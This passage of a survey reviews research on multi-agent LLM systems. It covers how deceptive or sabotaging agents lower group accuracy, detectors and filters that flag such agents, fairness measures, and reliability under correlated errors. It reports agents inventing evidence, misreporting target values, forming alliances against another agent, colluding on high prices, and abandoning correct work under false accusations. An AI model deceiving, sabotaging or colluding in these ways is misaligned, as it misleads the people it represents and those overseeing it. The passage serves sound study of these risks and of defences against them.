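| No malicious agent | 75.8% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Argues for an inferior answer | 67.2% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| Presents false claims as facts | 57.0% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| Shifts the question | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.5% |
| Prolongs the discussion | 74.5% | 71.0% | 74.7% |

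False claims hurt decentralised groups most, especially on open-ended tasks. Their accuracy fell from 84 to 55 per cent on programming and from 70 to 45 per cent on biographies, while the other two structures lost only 10 or 11 points on each. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a central check. Once a false claim enters an open discussion, every member can build on it.

Open-ended tasks probably make it easier for a false claim to spread. An agent that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question can stick to it whatever the others write. In a biography, a false date can enter an otherwise correct text, and each agent that copies the date makes it look better supported.

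On other tasks, decentralised groups performed well under attack. When the malicious agent argued for an inferior answer, decentralised groups lost 12 points on each multiple-choice set, while centralised groups lost 14. Centralised groups lost the fewest points on average across the four attacks, but they also had the lowest scores before the attacks. If bad advice were the only threat, a user would have got better results from a decentralised group.

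Xie and colleagues write that layered groups kept high accuracy on both arithmetic datasets under every attack, but in their table, accuracy on one dataset falls from 94 to 69 per cent when the malicious agent changes the question. This may be because a validator can approve a correct solution to the changed question.

Agents that prolonged the discussion hardly affected accuracy but made the models process more text. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the increase was 68 per cent in decentralised groups, 53 per cent in layered groups and 33 per cent in centralised ones.

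In a further programming test with an agent that shifted the question, the accuracy of decentralised groups fell from 56 per cent with three members to 31 per cent with six. Accuracy also fell with more rounds of discussion. Adding honest members would help if they voted independently, but in these groups each additional member can also adopt and repeat the false framing. The test varied group size only in groups under attack, so some of the fall may reflect the difficulty of coordinating six agents.

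Removing a malicious agent helps only if someone can identify it. Xie and colleagues built a detector that infers a personality profile from each agent's messages and questions agents that act out of character. In decentralised groups answering multiple-choice questions, it found 74 per cent of the agents that argued for inferior answers but only 56 per cent of those that prolonged the discussion. Between 18 and 24 per cent of the agents it flagged were innocent.

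In a separate test with agents that argued for worse answers, removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by around 10 points in several knowledge and arithmetic settings. Removal lowered accuracy on programming, perhaps because the team lost a worker. Reminding the agent of its role, instead of removing it, raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

### One deceptive model among seven

Some systems combine several models purely to get a better answer. In a Mixture of Agents, the models work in layers, and each layer reads the previous layer's answers. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a system of seven models. Three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the new answers into one.

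Wolf and colleagues gave a layered system of seven models 805 questions and measured how often a judging model preferred its answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model, after correcting for length. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1 per cent of these comparisons by itself and 49.2 per cent as the system's aggregator. The researchers then told one second-layer model, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9 per cent, so one deceptive model cancelled the whole gain from combining seven.

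This was the worst case they found for a single deceiver on these questions. In another series of tests, one deceiver lowered the win rate from 48.3 to 43.8 per cent. Two lowered it to 38.1 per cent, about the level of the single model, and three to 24.7 per cent.

A second task distinguishes the harm of deception from the harm of losing an agent's work. The models answered multiple-choice questions about a long text, but each agent saw only part of the text and the aggregator saw none of it. When every agent was honest, the system answered 92.8 per cent of the questions correctly. With one deceiver in the second layer, it answered 44.3 per cent correctly, not far above the 37.9 per cent that the aggregator scored with no help.

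When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceiver together with its part of the text, accuracy rose by 45.1 points. This means that only about 3.4 of the 48.5 points lost came from missing information, and the rest came from the deceiver's arguments.

False claims can also do more damage if they enter early. Wolf and colleagues tested a version where every agent except the aggregator had the full text, and placed three deceivers in either the first or the second layer. Accuracy was 23.2 per cent with the deceivers in the first layer and 64.2 per cent with them in the second, next to the aggregator. Honest models passed on the first-layer deceivers' claims, even though these models had the text and knew the correct answer. Second-layer deceivers read honest answers before writing their own, which weakened their arguments. When they ignored those answers, they were more dangerous because they were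 next to the aggregator.

The most effective defence against a single deceiver was a filter that sorts the three second-layer answers into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller one. On the divided text, this raised accuracy from 44 to 82 per cent. On the 805 questions, it raised the win rate from 37.9 to 50.2 per cent, slightly above that of the honest system. Like the filter for numbers in the agreement games, it relies on an honest majority. If two of the three models gave the same false answer, the filter would discard the honest one.

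### Is a hierarchy safer?

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, but their main experiments never put a faulty agent in charge. Wolf and colleagues always used an honest aggregator. Xie and colleagues warn that a centralised group may become highly vulnerable if the attacker is the coordinator, but they don't report separate results for this case.

A dishonest agent can do more damage as a judge, where it can reject every good answer, than as a contributor whose bad answers an honest judge can reject. In the seven-model system, a dishonest aggregator could write a wrong final answer regardless of what the other six models had written. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunts, fewer honest agents cooperated when the deceiver was at the hub of a star network than when it was elsewhere.

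Three smaller tests by Huang and colleagues support this concern:

- **Camel.** The programming score was 25.3 when the agent that gives instructions was faulty, and 29.3 when the agent that follows them was.
- **MetaGPT.** The score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.
- **AgentVerse.** Its arithmetic score was 16 with a faulty solver whose instructions they had rewritten. Adding a faulty critic lowered it to 14, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 2.

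When they corrupted messages in AgentVerse instead, the corresponding scores were 20, 14 and 12. The test had only 50 arithmetic questions, so the difference between 14 and 12 is one question and the difference between 14 and 2 is six. Huang and colleagues do not classify Camel and MetaGPT as hierarchical, so the danger extends to any agent that sets the others' tasks.

An honest coordinator may not offer much protection either. In TAMAS, Kavathekar and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage its team with false or nonsensical output. Averaged over ten models, the attack succeeded in 44 per cent of AutoGen runs with a central agent and in 47 per cent with each of the two leaderless arrangements. A central agent helped more when two agents with similar jobs deliberately contradicted each other. Those attacks succeeded in 10 per cent of runs with a central agent, and in 23 and 14 per cent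 in the two leaderless arrangements.

Agents that colluded succeeded less often, in 3 to 13 per cent of runs on average. (The paper's text gives a range of 2 to 16 per cent, but its individual results range from 0 to 34 per cent.) An attack counted as successful only if both colluding agents completed the harmful task, and sometimes just one did. The agents almost never refused, so the low rates don't mean that the teams resisted.

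### Structures designed to tolerate error

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, searched for team structures that can cope with errors from the start. They studied random failure, not deception. All agents work on the same problem, and in each round every agent gives a random answer with probability p. The agents read their neighbours' answers, revise their own, and finally take a majority vote.

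Zhou and colleagues measure accuracy at six values of p, from 0 to 1. They define resilience as the area under the accuracy curve divided by the accuracy at p = 0. If a team's accuracy is 80, 78, 72, 60, 40 and 20 per cent as p rises in steps of 0.2, the area under the curve is 60 and the resilience is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. A weak team that declines slowly can therefore score higher than a strong one, as in the first orchard study.

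Their method has two stages:

1. A language model, trained with a program that predicts resilience, proposes who should read whose answers within a fixed number of links.
2. Another model rewrites each agent's instructions, using cases in which its neighbours corrected or misled it.

On mathematics problems, the resulting teams had an average resilience of 0.84 across nine combinations of agents and links. Randomly connected teams whose instructions came from an existing optimisation method averaged 0.80, so good instructions may account for much of the resilience, as with Huang and colleagues' Challenger.

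The layout that Zhou and colleagues show for ten agents has no centre, and each agent has the same number of links. This seems to conflict with the case for hierarchy because the two studies set different problems. In ResMAS, any agent may fail in any round, so a team that relied on one agent would be fragile. In Huang and colleagues' main experiments, the fault always lay with a worker and the agent above it was sound. A hierarchy suits a team that can trust its coordinator and give it more than one answer to choose from, while equal links suit a team that doesn't know which member will fail.

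More agents and links generally increased resilience in ResMAS, while larger groups did worse in Xie and colleagues' test. The kind of error also explains this difference. Random answers vary and tend to cancel out in a vote, but a malicious agent keeps pushing the same false idea, and each link gives that idea another chance to spread.

### What still applies to current models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. With current models, the exact losses may differ, and tricks such as the false comment about a bug may no longer work. Honest teams would probably also fail less often at tasks of this difficulty.

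But better models strengthen the disruptive agent as well as the team. When Huang and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, an agent with rewritten instructions lowered the scores of linear teams by 37 points, up from 17. They attribute the greater damage to GPT-4o being better at following the instruction to hide its errors.

Wolf and colleagues found that a stronger aggregator limited the damage on one task but not on the other. On questions about a text that the other agents had read in full, one deceiver that argued against the correct answer lowered the smallest Llama aggregator's score by 26 points and the largest one's by 7. On the 805 open-ended questions, the loss was about the same for all aggregator sizes.

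Hierarchical teams have also coped better with a bad worker when built on some other models. With Llama 3.1 70B, they lost 9 or 21 points, depending on the method, while the linear and flat teams lost between 35 and 62. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, they lost 18 or 4 points on arithmetic, while linear teams lost as many as 64. The agent in charge was again honest in these tests.

Lee and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol agents gave up correct answers after hearing from confident adversaries. This is the clearest sign that the basic weakness persists in a much newer model.

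## Fairness among the agents

Two groups can lose the same number of points and divide the loss very differently. A group's total leaves three questions about fairness open:

- Do all agents receive equal shares?
- Does the deceiver profit at the others' expense?
- Does each agent receive a share in proportion to its contribution?

The answers can differ within a single game. In the earlier public goods game, every point contributed returns 0.4 points to each of four players. If three players contribute all 20 of their points and the fourth contributes nothing, each player receives 24 points from the pot, so its benefits are equal. But the free rider keeps its own 20 points and ends with 44, while the others end with 24. It also receives a quarter of the pot's returns without contributing anything.

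### Equal shares and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the agents' payoffs are. It is the sum of the absolute differences in payoff between every pair of agents, divided by the number of agents times the group's total payoff. It is 0 when all agents receive the same payoff and (N − 1)/N when one of N agents receives everything, which is 0.75 for four agents and 0.99 for a hundred. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) subtracts the coefficient from 1 and calls the result equality, so a higher number means more equal payoffs.

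In the four-player stag hunt, one deceiver can earn 3 points while three honest hunters earn nothing. Three pairs then differ by 3 points each, for a total of 9, and 9 ÷ (4 × 3) = 0.75. The table shows what happens as the honest hunters give up one by one.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Group total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunt the stag | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 |
| One hunts a hare | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
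| Two hunt hares | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Three hunt hares | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 9 | 0.25 |
| All hunt hares | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0 |

Inequality disappears when cooperation collapses completely. The coefficient is 0 whether a group splits 40 points equally or 12, so it means little without the total. If nobody earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a tiny number to the average payoff, so a group that earns nothing counts as perfectly equal. The paper reports the coefficient alongside the average amount of resources and the share of cooperators.

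A group can have both a large surplus and equal shares. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a trained program divided a common pool among human players. It produced a surplus about 150 per cent greater than a proportional rule did, which was the best of the simpler rules, and it also made shares more equal. The program gave out less when the pool was low, and its shares became more generous and more equal as the pool grew.

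A high total reward can also depend on excluding some agents. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents to gather apples in a shared orchard. When only one agent could remove others from the game for 25 steps, it guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the rest. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could more easily keep one another out. Perolat and colleagues therefore report equality alongside total reward, sustainability and a measure of peace, which falls when agents remove one another.

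### The deceiver's premium

The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on who receives the larger share. If the one player with 3 points were an honest hunter who no longer trusted the others to cooperate, the coefficient would still be 0.75. The deceiver's premium accounts for this by measuring the percentage by which the deceiver's payoff exceeds the honest agents' average payoff.

In the experiment by El Mir and colleagues, an agent that always broke its promise earned 3 points a round under the rules, while the honest agents averaged 1.5, so the deceiver's premium was 100 per cent. When the deceiver sat at the hub of a star network, few honest agents trusted it. The honest agents' average rose to 2.6 points, and the premium fell to about 15 per cent. If every honest agent hunted hares, they would also earn 3 points each and the premium would be zero, so the premium, like the Gini coefficient,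 can look best when nobody cooperates.

A deceiver can also earn a premium over the other agents and still score lower than it would have without deceiving. Groups without a deceiver averaged 8.0 points per agent. The constant deceiver earned about 5 points a round less than that, though it finished 1.5 points ahead of the agents it had harmed.

The agent that broke its word half the time earned 2.64 points a round, 11 per cent more than the honest agents' 2.37. But the margins of error are 0.80 and 0.73 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. El Mir and colleagues describe the 11 per cent as the deceiver extracting the surplus from cooperation, but the deceiver would have earned more, 3 points a round, by always hunting hare. The group caught a stag in only 12 per cent of rounds, roughly a quarter of those in which the deceiver hunted one, so it averaged about 2.4 points when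 it hunted stag.

### Unequal losses among honest agents

In the stag hunts, the largest gap in earnings was between two kinds of honest agent. Against a constant deceiver, models that tended to switch to hares after a betrayal earned 2.42 points a round, 5.4 times the 0.45 earned by models that tended to keep cooperating. Against an intermittent deceiver, the ratio fell to 2.6 because those that kept cooperating sometimes caught a stag.

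These averages allow a rough estimate of inequality within a group. If the deceiver replaces one of the two persistent cooperators, the four payoffs are about 3, 2.42, 2.42 and 0.45, and the Gini coefficient is 0.23. If it replaces one of the models that stop cooperating, both persistent cooperators remain and the coefficient is 0.38. The same deception therefore produces more inequality in a group with more persistent cooperators.

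El Mir and colleagues call the loss that persistent cooperators suffer an "alignment tax", and worry that training models to be cooperative could make them easy to exploit. They add that their experiments can't establish this, because the models differ in size and design as well as in training.

Whether the outcome was disproportionate depends on what counts as a contribution. The persistent hunters put in the most cooperative effort and received the least, but with a constant deceiver in the group, their effort produced nothing for anyone. Only a rule that rewards effort rather than results would compensate them. The question is easier to answer in the common pot, where every contribution helps all the players.

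### Inequality in the fishery

Kulshreshtha and colleagues report the Gini coefficient for groups with and without an uncooperative agent, averaged over their six strategies. The last column translates each coefficient into a hypothetical group of four agents, where one catches more and the other three catch equal amounts.

| Model | Gini without an uncooperative agent | Gini with one | One agent's catch as a multiple of each other agent's |
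|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.05 | 0.33 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Large | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

Inequality rose for every model. It grew by a factor of two to six according to the paper's text, but the table shows a factor of 1.75 to 6.6 for the four models that started above zero. The two GPT models started at zero, so their increase can't be expressed as a ratio.

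Of the groups with an uncooperative agent, Mistral Large's has the most equal shares, and its rise in inequality from 0.04 to 0.07 is within the margins of error. But its agents' average catch fell by two thirds, to 20.2 tons, so they were almost equally badly off. The study reports the average catch of all agents together, so its table doesn't show whether the uncooperative agent came out ahead.

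The coefficient can even be higher when every agent is better off. In the earlier example, where a greedy agent takes 25 tons a month, the coefficient is 0.18 if the others don't cut back and the lake empties. If they cut back enough to save the lake, every agent catches more fish, but the coefficient rises to 0.25.

### Unfair results without a saboteur

Agents can treat one another unfairly without being told to do harm. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up small groups of agents, each pursuing its own objective. Most conditions had only a handful of runs, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

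In one test, agents A, B and C queued for a processor with 20 cheap hours. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. C often returned the favour, and once explained, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours and finish their jobs, while B didn't finish. Charging $80 for each move made the alliance temporary.

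This result was unfair to B, but the alliance produced two completed jobs, compared with none if the agents had simply waited in line. Without any favours, all three agents would have completed their first stage in 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours, which was too short for a second stage. At the higher price, a second stage would have cost $600, and each agent would have had only $500.

Another test shows how a lie can change each agent's share of the score without lowering the total. A drone with a full map told a second drone what each target was worth. The second drone then chose a target, and the first took one of those left. The first drone had instructions to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. Over eight trials, it misreported an average of 56.2 per cent of the values.

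The paper prints one game in full, but its columns for true and reported values appear to be swapped. As printed, the second drone always chooses the target with the highest true value, which it couldn't see. With the columns switched back, the first drone earned 8 points over four rounds and the second earned 4. If the first drone had told the truth, the second could have taken the best target each time, and the scores would have been 4 and 8. The team earns 12 points either way, so a measure of the group's loss would not have detected the deception.

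An agent can also gain an advantage from information without lying. In a price negotiation, Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain went to the seller, where 0.5 is an even split. When the seller knew the buyer's maximum price, its share reached 0.56 in one set of negotiations and 0.68 in the other. In the second set, the seller's cost was $70 and the buyer's limit was $150, so a share of 0.68 means a price of about $124 instead of $110. But the effect was inconsistent. A vague hint about the buyer's urgency slightly lowered the seller's share in one set, and firmer information almost eliminated agreement in the other.

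An unequal division of work can stop a group from finishing a project. Three agents had five rounds to claim a project's three necessary steps, each with its own reward, and were warned that the project would fail if any step went unclaimed. When two of the steps paid very little for the time they took, the agents left at least one unclaimed in all three runs. With more balanced rewards, they failed in one of six runs.

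### Honest agents under suspicion

A group that defends itself may unfairly suspect, ignore or exclude an honest member. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured suspicion in an eight-player version of Werewolf. After every statement, the speaker privately reported whether the statement was deceptive. The other players also judged whether it was deceptive and gave a suspicion score.

| Role | Average suspicion | Average share of observers calling a statement deceptive |
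|---|---|---|
| Villager | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| Werewolf | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Seer | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 60.8% | 60.5% |

The honest Seer and Doctor both have reasons to hold back information, and they attracted more suspicion than the Werewolves. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2 per cent before it revealed what it knew and 48.5 per cent afterwards. Suspicion of the Doctor averaged 62.1 per cent when its protection failed and 54.3 per cent when it worked.

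Some of these judgements were accurate. Villagers themselves labelled 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out. An observer could therefore correctly judge a statement deceptive while mistaking which side the player was on.

The sample size is also unclear. Agarwal and colleagues report 100 games with 32.4 statements each, but analyse only 324 statements, which would be ten games' worth. In their summary, they report 7,320 statements and put suspicion of the Doctor at 44 to 46 per cent, not 60.8 per cent.

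A false-accusation rate needs to be compared with chance, because most members of a group are usually innocent. In this eight-player game, the Werewolves normally kill one player before the first vote. A villager who then votes at random among the six other survivors has a 67 per cent chance of accusing an innocent player, because four of the six are innocent. *SocialGym* (2026) compares 2,082 votes in Werewolf, and votes in other games with hidden roles, with chance. Some models were not reliably better than chance in some of the games.

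Automated detectors have the same problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes one that learns the normal patterns of numerical activity inside agents' models and flags any agent that deviates too far from them. Its designers set the threshold to balance false alarms against missed attackers. An honest agent with an unusual role or way of working is more likely to cross that threshold.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) describes a method that scores how much each agent contributes to the final decision, treats outliers as malicious and cuts their links. It reports a detection success rate of 93 per cent. But an honest agent may also look like an outlier if it is the only one with the right answer.

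Even a good detector can flag mostly innocent agents if attackers are rare. If one agent in a hundred is malicious, a detector that catches 93 per cent of malicious agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones will flag, on average, about five honest agents for every malicious one it catches. Xie and colleagues' detector did better, with 18 to 24 per cent of its flags falling on innocent agents, but their groups were small and always included a malicious agent.

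A flagged agent can face severe consequences. *BARD-MARL* (2026), which tests detection among simulated traffic lights that exchange messages, cuts the suspect's links to its neighbours. Discarding extreme values is milder but can be just as one-sided. In the number games, an honest agent that makes an unusually high or low proposal loses its influence for that round, whatever its reasons.

Some defences penalise every agent for one agent's conduct. In another test by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. If their requests totalled more than 20 units, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)². If four agents ask for their fair share of 4 units and one asks for 8, the greedy agent gets about 5.6 units and the others get about 2.8 each. The penalty wastes capacity and still leaves the greedy agent better off than if it had asked for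 4.

False accusations can also lead agents to damage good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied how agents respond when someone falsely claims that their finished work is wrong. The work had already passed a check, but the agents couldn't verify the claim themselves, so they should have kept the work and asked for evidence. Across 14 recent models, agents damaged correct work in up to 60.06 per cent of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported their original version.

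A liar could exploit this by accusing an honest agent, as long as it doesn't lose credibility itself. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) proposes testing that condition by recording what observers in Werewolf believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation.

### Harm to scores and harm to people

An LLM agent that scores nothing in an experimental stag hunt loses only points, but when an agent negotiates for someone, that person bears the loss. Equal results for agents don't guarantee equal results for people. If four agents earn $10 each and three of them work for the same owner, the Gini coefficient among the agents is 0, but that owner receives $30 and the other owner receives $10.

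The people who lose may have no agent in the group. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three seller agents compete on price for ten rounds, without instructing them to cooperate. In 4 of 15 runs, prices rose or stayed high. Sellers that all charge the same high price can share the profits equally at their customers' expense.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how an agent's model affects the person it represents. For one week, agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. In two of four parallel markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus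 represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times.

The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). These averages could hide unfair deals, because deals that favoured opposite sides would cancel out. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

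No agent in this experiment had instructions to deceive, and the participants were volunteers from one company. They exchanged goods only on the terms set in a market where every agent was Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model. The price gaps show how much people could lose when a weaker agent represents them, and the ratings suggest that user complaints would be a poor way to detect that loss.

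## Reliability of the group

Reliability is dependable performance across repeated runs, different wordings of the task and different groups of agents. It matters because people who give a job to a group of agents get the result of one run, not the average of many.

Two groups with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose groups A and B each succeed in 90 per cent of their attempts at ten tasks. Group A always solves the same nine and fails the tenth, so its users can learn to give that task to someone else. Group B has a 90 per cent chance of solving any of the ten on each attempt, so its users can't predict which attempts will fail.

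Reliability also differs from resistance to attack. In the shared fishery, groups of GPT-5-mini agents kept the fish population alive in every cooperative run, but in only 20 per cent of runs with an uncooperative agent.

### Success on every attempt

If group B's runs are independent, it completes eight in a row with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming problems, where tests can identify a working program among the attempts, but a customer-service agent has to get every customer's request right.

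To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers divide the number of sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded by the total number of sets of k attempts. If a group succeeds in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60 per cent. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100 per cent.

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it solved only 25 per cent of the tasks in all eight attempts. If it had a 61 per cent chance on every task, eight independent attempts would all succeed only 2 per cent of the time. The real figure is much higher because tasks differ in difficulty and the model solves some of them almost every time. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore make a system look less reliable than it is.

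Newer models still show a gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54 per cent of the tasks in one category at least once in three attempts, but only 31 per cent all three times. In another category it failed every attempt, so the gap was zero. A small gap shows that an agent is consistent, but it may be consistently failing.

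In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy. Their 12 metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm its failures do. The score for consistency of outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

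One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over this period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Outcomes varied between runs even though the experimenters turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it.

One of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Rabanser and colleagues studied single agents and left out deliberate attacks. A reliability estimate for a group must also include the chance that the group contains a disruptive agent.

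### The chance that a disruptive agent is present

Suppose each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of being disruptive. A group of 50 then has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one disruptive agent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The chance is 5 per cent for a group of five and 63 per cent for a group of 100.

The chance that a group includes disruptive agents lowers the performance that users can expect. Suppose the group of 50 succeeds 90 per cent of the time with no disruptive agent, 60 per cent with one and 30 per cent with two or more. If these cases have probabilities of 61, 31 and 9 per cent (rounded), the group succeeds about 75 per cent of the time overall, compared with the 90 per cent that someone would expect after testing it only with honest agents.

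The importance of this exposure depends on how many sound agents the task needs. The table gives the chance that a group of 50 has too few. In the middle column, each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of being disruptive. In the last column, a shared flaw makes all 50 agents disruptive in 1 per cent of groups, and no agents are disruptive in the other groups.

| Sound agents needed | Independent agents | One shared flaw |
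|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 39% | 1% |
| More than half | Almost 0 | 1% |
| At least one | Almost 0 | 1% |

The probability that any given agent is disruptive is the same in both columns. A shared flaw makes a task that needs every agent to cooperate more likely to succeed, because the disruptive agents are concentrated in fewer groups. But it also removes the protection that voting or spare agents should provide.

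The lower two rows are optimistic even for independent agents. The middle row assumes that disruptive agents only vote and don't persuade anyone. The last row assumes that someone can recognise the one good answer among 50.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model have the same training and knowledge gaps, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They may differ only in their roles and in some randomness in their output. In the earlier example of three agents, majority voting raised accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent only because their errors were independent. If the three always gave the same answer, the vote would be no more accurate than a single agent.

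Most groups fall between these extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' results is ρ, the share of agents that are right has a variance of

p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For independent agents, ρ is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ N. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. This number is its effective size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces this correction to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. As a group grows, its effective size levels off near 1 ÷ ρ.

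*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between agents in groups that bet on which of two answers was correct. The correlation among honest copies of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.70, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The group of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. Group accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 per cent as the groups grew from 5 agents to 40.

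Preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people or other models prefer, was partly the cause. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing agents from two model families lowered the correlation to about 0.40 and raised the effective size of a group of ten agents to about 2.2. The models were small, and the questions centred on common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more frequent.

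Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions.

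Voting can still work well when agents fail on different items. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among three agents that reported hazard codes for chemicals corrected 36 of 37 failures by a single agent. But the test used only seven chemicals. One model failed on one of them and another model on three, and if the failures were random, there would be a four in seven chance of no overlap. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models fail independently.

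### When multiplying reliabilities goes wrong

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, which assumes that the parts fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption in 18,000 tasks, each handed from one agent to another. A program checked whether each agent followed fixed rules. When both agents used the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90.0 per cent of the time.

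Shared blind spots can't explain all of this, because the figure was still 79 per cent with models from different companies. A bad handover also makes the second agent's job harder. The replacement models differed in ability as well, so the 11-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

In the runs with different companies' models, the two agents failed 37.9 and 36.9 per cent of the time. From the published rates, it is possible to calculate how far multiplication misses:

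| Outcome | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14% | 33% |
| Both agents succeed | 39% | 58% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that multiplication overstates the benefit of redundancy, as the first row shows. If the second agent were a backup with failures correlated to this degree, the pair would fail more than twice as often as expected. But in a chain where both agents must succeed, multiplication underestimates the system's reliability. This error also matters, because a designer who relies on the second row's low estimate might add a backup that does little good.

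### Cascading failures and monoculture collapse

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Gradient Institute, 2025) distinguishes two ways one weakness can make a whole group fail.

In a cascading reliability failure, an error passes from agent to agent. The report gives the example of an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The next agent buys materials for 105,000 units, another reorganises the factory, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. Such errors are hard to anticipate because an LLM agent can do a difficult task very well and an easier one badly. The forecasting agent analyses complex market trends correctly but can't read a bar chart reliably.

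In a monoculture collapse, several agents separately make the same error. For example, five fraud-detection agents are built on one model, and fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misclassifies. All five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

A check that doesn't rely on the same model could stop either failure. A simple rule that compares orders with the factory's known capacity would catch the forecast of 105,000 units. A sixth fraud agent built on the same model would probably approve the same transactions as the other five.

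The Gradient Institute suggests different tests for the two problems. For cascades, testers can insert the single misread number into a simulation, measure the total cost and time how long a manager takes to find the source. For monocultures, they can show all the agents the same new kinds of fraud and see whether they make the same mistakes. If the agents disagree about familiar frauds but all miss the new ones, they probably share a blind spot.

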